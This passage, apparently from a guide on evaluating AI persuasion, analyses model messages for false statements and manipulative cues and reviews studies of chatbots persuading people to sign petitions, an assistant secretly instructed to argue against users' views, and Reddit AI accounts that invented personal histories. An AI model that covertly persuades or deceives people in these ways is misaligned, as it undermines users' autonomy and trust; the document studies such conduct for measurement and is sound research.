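| Messages with a false statement | 1 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Messages with a manipulative cue | 2 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Effect on support for the tax | 4 pp (1.7 to 6.3) | 2 pp (−0.3 to 4.3) | 7 pp (4.7 to 9.3) |
| Effect on belief that a similar tax halved obesity | 2 pp (−5 to 9) | 4 pp (−3 to 11) | 15 pp (8 to 22) |

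The intervals for support assume a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings. The intervals for the false belief account only for differences between readers, so they are slightly too narrow.

Combining the rows into one "manipulation score" can hide differences between the models. If the evaluator ranks the three models on convincingness, cues and effect on support, each comes first once, second once and third once, so they all have the same average rank of 2. Giving extra weight to one measure breaks the tie, but then the choice of weight determines which model comes first.

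She should instead report a separate finding for each question:

- **Persuasion.** Model C's messages raised support the most, by 3 points more than Model A's (interval 0.4 to 5.6). The difference between A and B could be due to chance.
- **Deception.** Model C's messages led 15 more readers in every hundred to believe a false claim, although specialists found no false statement in them.
- **Accuracy.** Nearly a quarter of Model B's messages contained a false statement. The survey detected no increase in false belief, but it asked about only one claim, and the true increase could be as large as 11 points.
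- **Manipulative cues.** More than half of Model B's messages contained one. The report should say how closely the labellers agreed and should not suggest that the cues worked.
- **Readers' opinions.** Readers found Model A's messages the most convincing. A campaign might care about that for the sake of its reputation, but it doesn't make A the most persuasive.

Any figure that comes from software needs to be reported with a human check. For example, "The judge found cues in 55% of messages" is incomplete without how well the judge agreed with experts on a random sample of the same messages.

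The evaluator can also use the disagreements to decide what to test next. Model C's messages probably imply that the tax halved obesity without stating it. She could randomly assign new readers to the original messages or a corrected version. If fewer readers of the corrected version hold the false belief and the effect on support falls from 7 points to 3, the misleading passage probably caused much of the persuasion. For Model B, she could remove the cues and see whether support changes.

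A company can decide whether to release a model without combining its measures into a single score. It can set a limit for each measure before collecting data, and investigate any model that exceeds one. This way, a good rating from readers can't make up for a large deceptive effect. But more limits mean more false alarms. With three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, about 14% of harmless models would fail at least one. The company can allow for this by repeating a failed test with new readers before it acts.

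## From survey results to real behaviour

In the example with three models, the evaluator pays people to read the messages and then asks for their opinions. A campaign for the drinks tax needs signatures, often from people who would rather delete the message. An accurate survey result could still mislead the campaign, because readers who change their minds may not sign, and most people outside the survey may never read the message.

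### Persuading people to sign a real petition

In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and actions in the same people. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults from Prolific. Each participant rated their support for one of eight real petitions, about issues such as child poverty and facial recognition, then talked to a language model for about seven minutes and rated the petition again. The model had instructions to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim, while the control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

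All participants could then sign. To count as signers, they had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and press the button.

The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people could also donate part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, and the conversation raised the average gift by 8p. In a task where people earned money for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times, it added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer significant without the child poverty petition. These results show that a short conversation can change behaviour, at least when the act is easy and can be done immediately afterwards. The donation contest with canvassers had equally small stakes. Hackenburg and colleagues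 say that more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated, still needs testing.

### Whether changes of opinion predict signatures

The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated each condition's effect on support for the petition and on signing, then correlated the two. They did the same with how much participants said they had learned. The intervals in this table are approximate:

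| Correlation across conditions | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Reported learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The intervals are wide because each condition counts as one data point, however many people took part. To calculate them, convert the correlation *r* to

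*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

With *k* conditions, *z* has a standard error of 1/√(*k* − 3). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below *z* to 1.96 above it, with both ends converted back to correlations. If the true correlation between support and signing is the same in both experiments, combining them gives an interval from −0.37 to 0.51.

Chance error in the effects also pulls these correlations towards zero. In the second experiment, a test of whether the eight strategies differed in signatures gave a chi-squared of 22.42, where chance alone would give about 7. So roughly 7/22.42, or 31%, of the variation in signatures between strategies was noise. That would shrink a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.66, even if the effects on support had no error.

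Allowing for noise, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.6. In that case, by the formula used earlier for ratings, the prompt that changed opinions more would also win more signatures about 70% of the time. The study therefore doesn't rule out a link between opinions and signatures, but it does show that the effect on opinions is an unreliable way to choose a prompt for winning signatures, even at the highest plausible correlation.

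The results on learning are firmer. In the first experiment, the interval for the link between learning and support lies entirely above the one for learning and signing, so conditions that taught people more changed opinions without a matching rise in signatures. The strategies also performed differently on the two outcomes. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for asking people to plan when and how they would act and 16.2 for giving information about the issue. A campaign that chose the information prompt for its effect on opinions would have gained about a third fewer extra signatures than one that used the combined prompt.

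The correlations compare persuasive conversations only with one another. All eight strategies produced significantly more signatures than the neutral chat, so an evaluator who finds that a model changes opinions has some reason to expect it can change behaviour too.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not strongly supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who had. They checked that this was not just because strong supporters had little room to move up the opinion scale.

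This could explain the weak correlation. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the drinks tax read one message, and another 100 of each read a second. The first message raises the opponents' support from 20 to 30 but leaves them unwilling to sign the petition, and has no effect on supporters. The second changes nobody's opinion but gets 20 more supporters to sign. An opinion survey would show an average effect of 5 points for the first message and none for the second, while the petition would show no effect for the first and 10 percentage points for the second.

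In experiments by Costello and colleagues, promoting a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it but did not significantly increase their willingness to post in support of it.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Participants in the petition study could hardly avoid the persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and offered them a custom-built assistant that could search the web and create images. Participants consented to possible exposure to persuasive content, whereas the Reddit researchers had not asked their subjects for such consent.

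After participants had used the assistant for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. During these eight weeks, people earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

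The covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations (interval from about zero to 0.069). This is roughly a tenth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

Many people in the covert group never received an argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and suggested economic topics for conversation, which raised that share to 60%.

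### Why low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap

If the 40% who never encountered the topic were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was

0.034/0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations

This division assumes that the hidden instruction could change opinions only through conversations that mentioned basic income, and that nobody in the comparison group heard such arguments from their own assistant. The result is an average for people who encountered the topic, and people who never discuss money or work might have reacted differently.

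Velez and colleagues made a stricter version of this calculation, counting people as exposed only if the assistant had argued the assigned side and subtracting the exposure in the comparison group. Assignment to the covert group raised exposure by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 (interval 0.000 to 0.136). They also had to assume that the instruction didn't make anyone less likely to hear the argument. Low exposure therefore accounts for about a factor of two in the tenfold gap, leaving the open conversation about five times as effective.

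The amount of text explains less than it first appears to. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. But people who encountered the topic in covert conversations had about 3.7 of them on average, so they read roughly 200 words in all, spread over several weeks, while they were trying to do something else.

Fading probably matters more, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect just after it ended, while some covert arguments were weeks old. In the "Levers" experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to 0.14, close to the top of the interval for the covert arguments. The exposure-adjusted estimate also rose to 0.14 among respondents who had an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey. But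 these respondents used the assistant differently from the others, so recency may not be the cause.

The researchers report that people with more openings for the topic were no more persuaded. Going by predictions from earlier conversations, the third of participants with the most openings heard an average of 1.87 covert arguments, and the third with the fewest heard 0.78. If each argument had added the same amount to the effect, the effects in the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The study was too small to detect that difference reliably, so it doesn't show that extra arguments have no effect.

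### The case that surveys overstate influence

To persuade someone, a message has to reach her and then convince her. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that nearly all experiments measure only the second step, because researchers pay people to complete the first. A campaign has to pay for both:

cost per person persuaded = cost of getting one person to engage/share of those people who are persuaded

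If it costs $6 to get someone to talk to a chatbot, and the conversation persuades 13% of people, each person persuaded costs $46. Persuading 20% would reduce this to $30, but if the share stayed at 13% and getting someone to talk cost ten times as much, it would rise to about $460. In simulations, Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $48–74 per person persuaded for chatbots and $100 for ordinary campaigning, but concluded that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. The chatbots in their experiments were only about as persuasive as videos, so newer models may have a larger advantage once people are talking to them.

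Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) makes a similar argument about online content generally. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise considers persuading people easy compared with getting their attention. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread.

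According to Anthropic data that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. About 0.01% contained a request for a voting recommendation.

People may also avoid a chatbot that they know is campaigning. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a planned conversation with a campaign to 3,600 people in the US and UK. They varied whether the partner was a person or a chatbot and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. Participants judged the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, and thought worse of the organisation using it. The authors suggest that such reactions could limit exposure. But although the chatbot led to worse judgements on five of six outcomes, it did not reduce willingness to take part.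 An explicit aim to persuade did reduce willingness in the UK. Participants were reacting to a description, so a better test would be to send real invitations and count how many people accept.

### Missing effects in elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now. One campaign in the 2026 midterms reported that 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot. Republican groups did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet in key races Democrats beat their polls by about four points. Tadepalli adds that the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained almost no real audience.

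The reply rate is strong evidence that attention is scarce. It also shows why election results can't settle how persuasive the chatbots were. Suppose that everyone who replied was as easy to persuade as the participants who had the open conversation about basic income. The campaign would have shifted the vote among the people it texted by

1.7% × 21% = 0.36 percentage points

An experiment would need about 300,000 voters in each group to detect an effect this small, and nobody could identify it in a four-point polling error, which has many possible causes. Among a million people, it would still amount to about 3,600 votes. The figures on advertisements are even weaker evidence about persuasive text, because a campaign may use AI only to produce the pictures. The influence operations failed to find an audience, so they too are evidence about reach rather than persuasiveness.

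### The case that surveys understate influence

A paid survey usually introduces people to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes. Someone's everyday assistant might be more persuasive, since it may know her circumstances, have her trust and return to a subject for months. The field experiment partly tested this possibility and offers little support for it. Trust in the assistant had grown slightly before the covert arguments began, but their effect was small and showed no sign of growing across the weekly surveys. People who trusted the assistant moved more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could be due to chance.

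Four weeks is a short time to build trust, though, and Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the arguments brief. They changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to be more persuasive. Stronger persuasion would carry a risk, since even these mild arguments made participants slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less inclined to keep using it.

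The effect of repeated exposure is hard to measure. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, so a second exposure could add to what remains of the first. But they estimate that an experiment to detect this build-up would need an unrealistic number of respondents. The weekly results from the assistant make a large build-up unlikely, at least for brief mentions, but do not rule out a small one.

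Linch argues that ethical and practical limits keep laboratory experiments from showing what models can do. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the Reddit experiment, where the models invented personal histories, the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The comparison is suggestive, but contractors' ratings measure something different from deltas, which Reddit users award to comments that change their views. The Reddit accounts also posted the best of 16 drafts, which could have improved their results even without the lies.

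The petition study gives a better reason to think that some surveys miss part of AI's influence. Supporters in that study barely changed their opinions but signed in greater numbers, and people who open a campaign's message are often supporters already. A survey of the general public's opinions would miss this effect.

Surveys are likely to overstate by a wide margin the influence of covert political persuasion through an everyday assistant, because the field experiment measured both the survey estimate and the actual influence in the same population. It would be wrong to divide survey estimates by ten in the same way for a charity's chatbot that supporters choose to talk to, because they would already be attentive and the chatbot's purpose would be to get them to act.

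### Choosing an outcome and recording exposure

The evaluator should measure the act she wants to draw a conclusion about, or the closest one she can record. For the drinks tax, that might be a completed signature on the real petition rather than a click on "I would sign". Both groups need the same chance to sign, in the same place and at the same time. The petition website can report the number of signatures from each group, so the evaluator doesn't have to store anyone's name. If she also wants to measure opinions, she could question a random half of the participants after the offer to sign and the rest before it, to check whether answering the questions affects who signs.

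A yes-or-no act usually takes more people than a rating. If *p* is the average share who act across the two groups and δ the difference to detect, each group needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of people who sign takes about 1,100 people per group. Having people rate their support beforehand helps less here than it does when measuring opinions, because many supporters never sign anything.

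To find out what happens outside a paid survey, she could email the message to residents who have agreed to receive research emails and compare it with an email on an unrelated subject. Both emails would have the same sender and subject line and end with the same link to the petition. Suppose these are the results:

| | Drinks-tax message | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
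| People who opened the email | 400 | 400 |
| People who signed | 50 | 30 |

The effect of sending the message was 5% − 3% = 2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7. The campaign needs this figure to decide whether to send the message. If the message affected only people who opened it, the effect on them was 2/0.4 = 5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.3. The evaluator shouldn't compare openers with non-openers, because people who open such emails may have been more likely to sign anyway.

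Some researchers also report a persuasion rate, the share of people who would not otherwise have acted but did so because the message reached them. Let *y* be the share who signed and *e* the share exposed to the message, in the treated group (*t*) and the control group (*c*), and let *y*₀ be the share who would sign without the message. The rate is

(*y*ₜ − *y*꜀)/(*e*ₜ − *e*꜀) × 1/(1 − *y*₀)

The persuasion rate here is 0.02/0.4 × 1/0.97 = 5.2%. The result depends heavily on the estimate of exposure. *Blameocracy* (2025) uses this method to study how political rhetoric that assigns blame affects donations. The persuasion rate is 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have seen it, and 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them.

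An opened email may go unread, so the evaluator should log whether the message arrived, whether participants opened it, and when and for how long it stayed on the screen, as far as they have agreed to share this. For a chatbot, she should record how often the subject came up, which side the model argued, how many words it used and how long before the final survey the exchange took place. She needs the same records for the control group, whose members may hear similar arguments elsewhere. Lower exposure than expected calls for a much larger sample. If only half the people see the message, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many participants, and if one in ten sees it, the study needs a hundred times as many.
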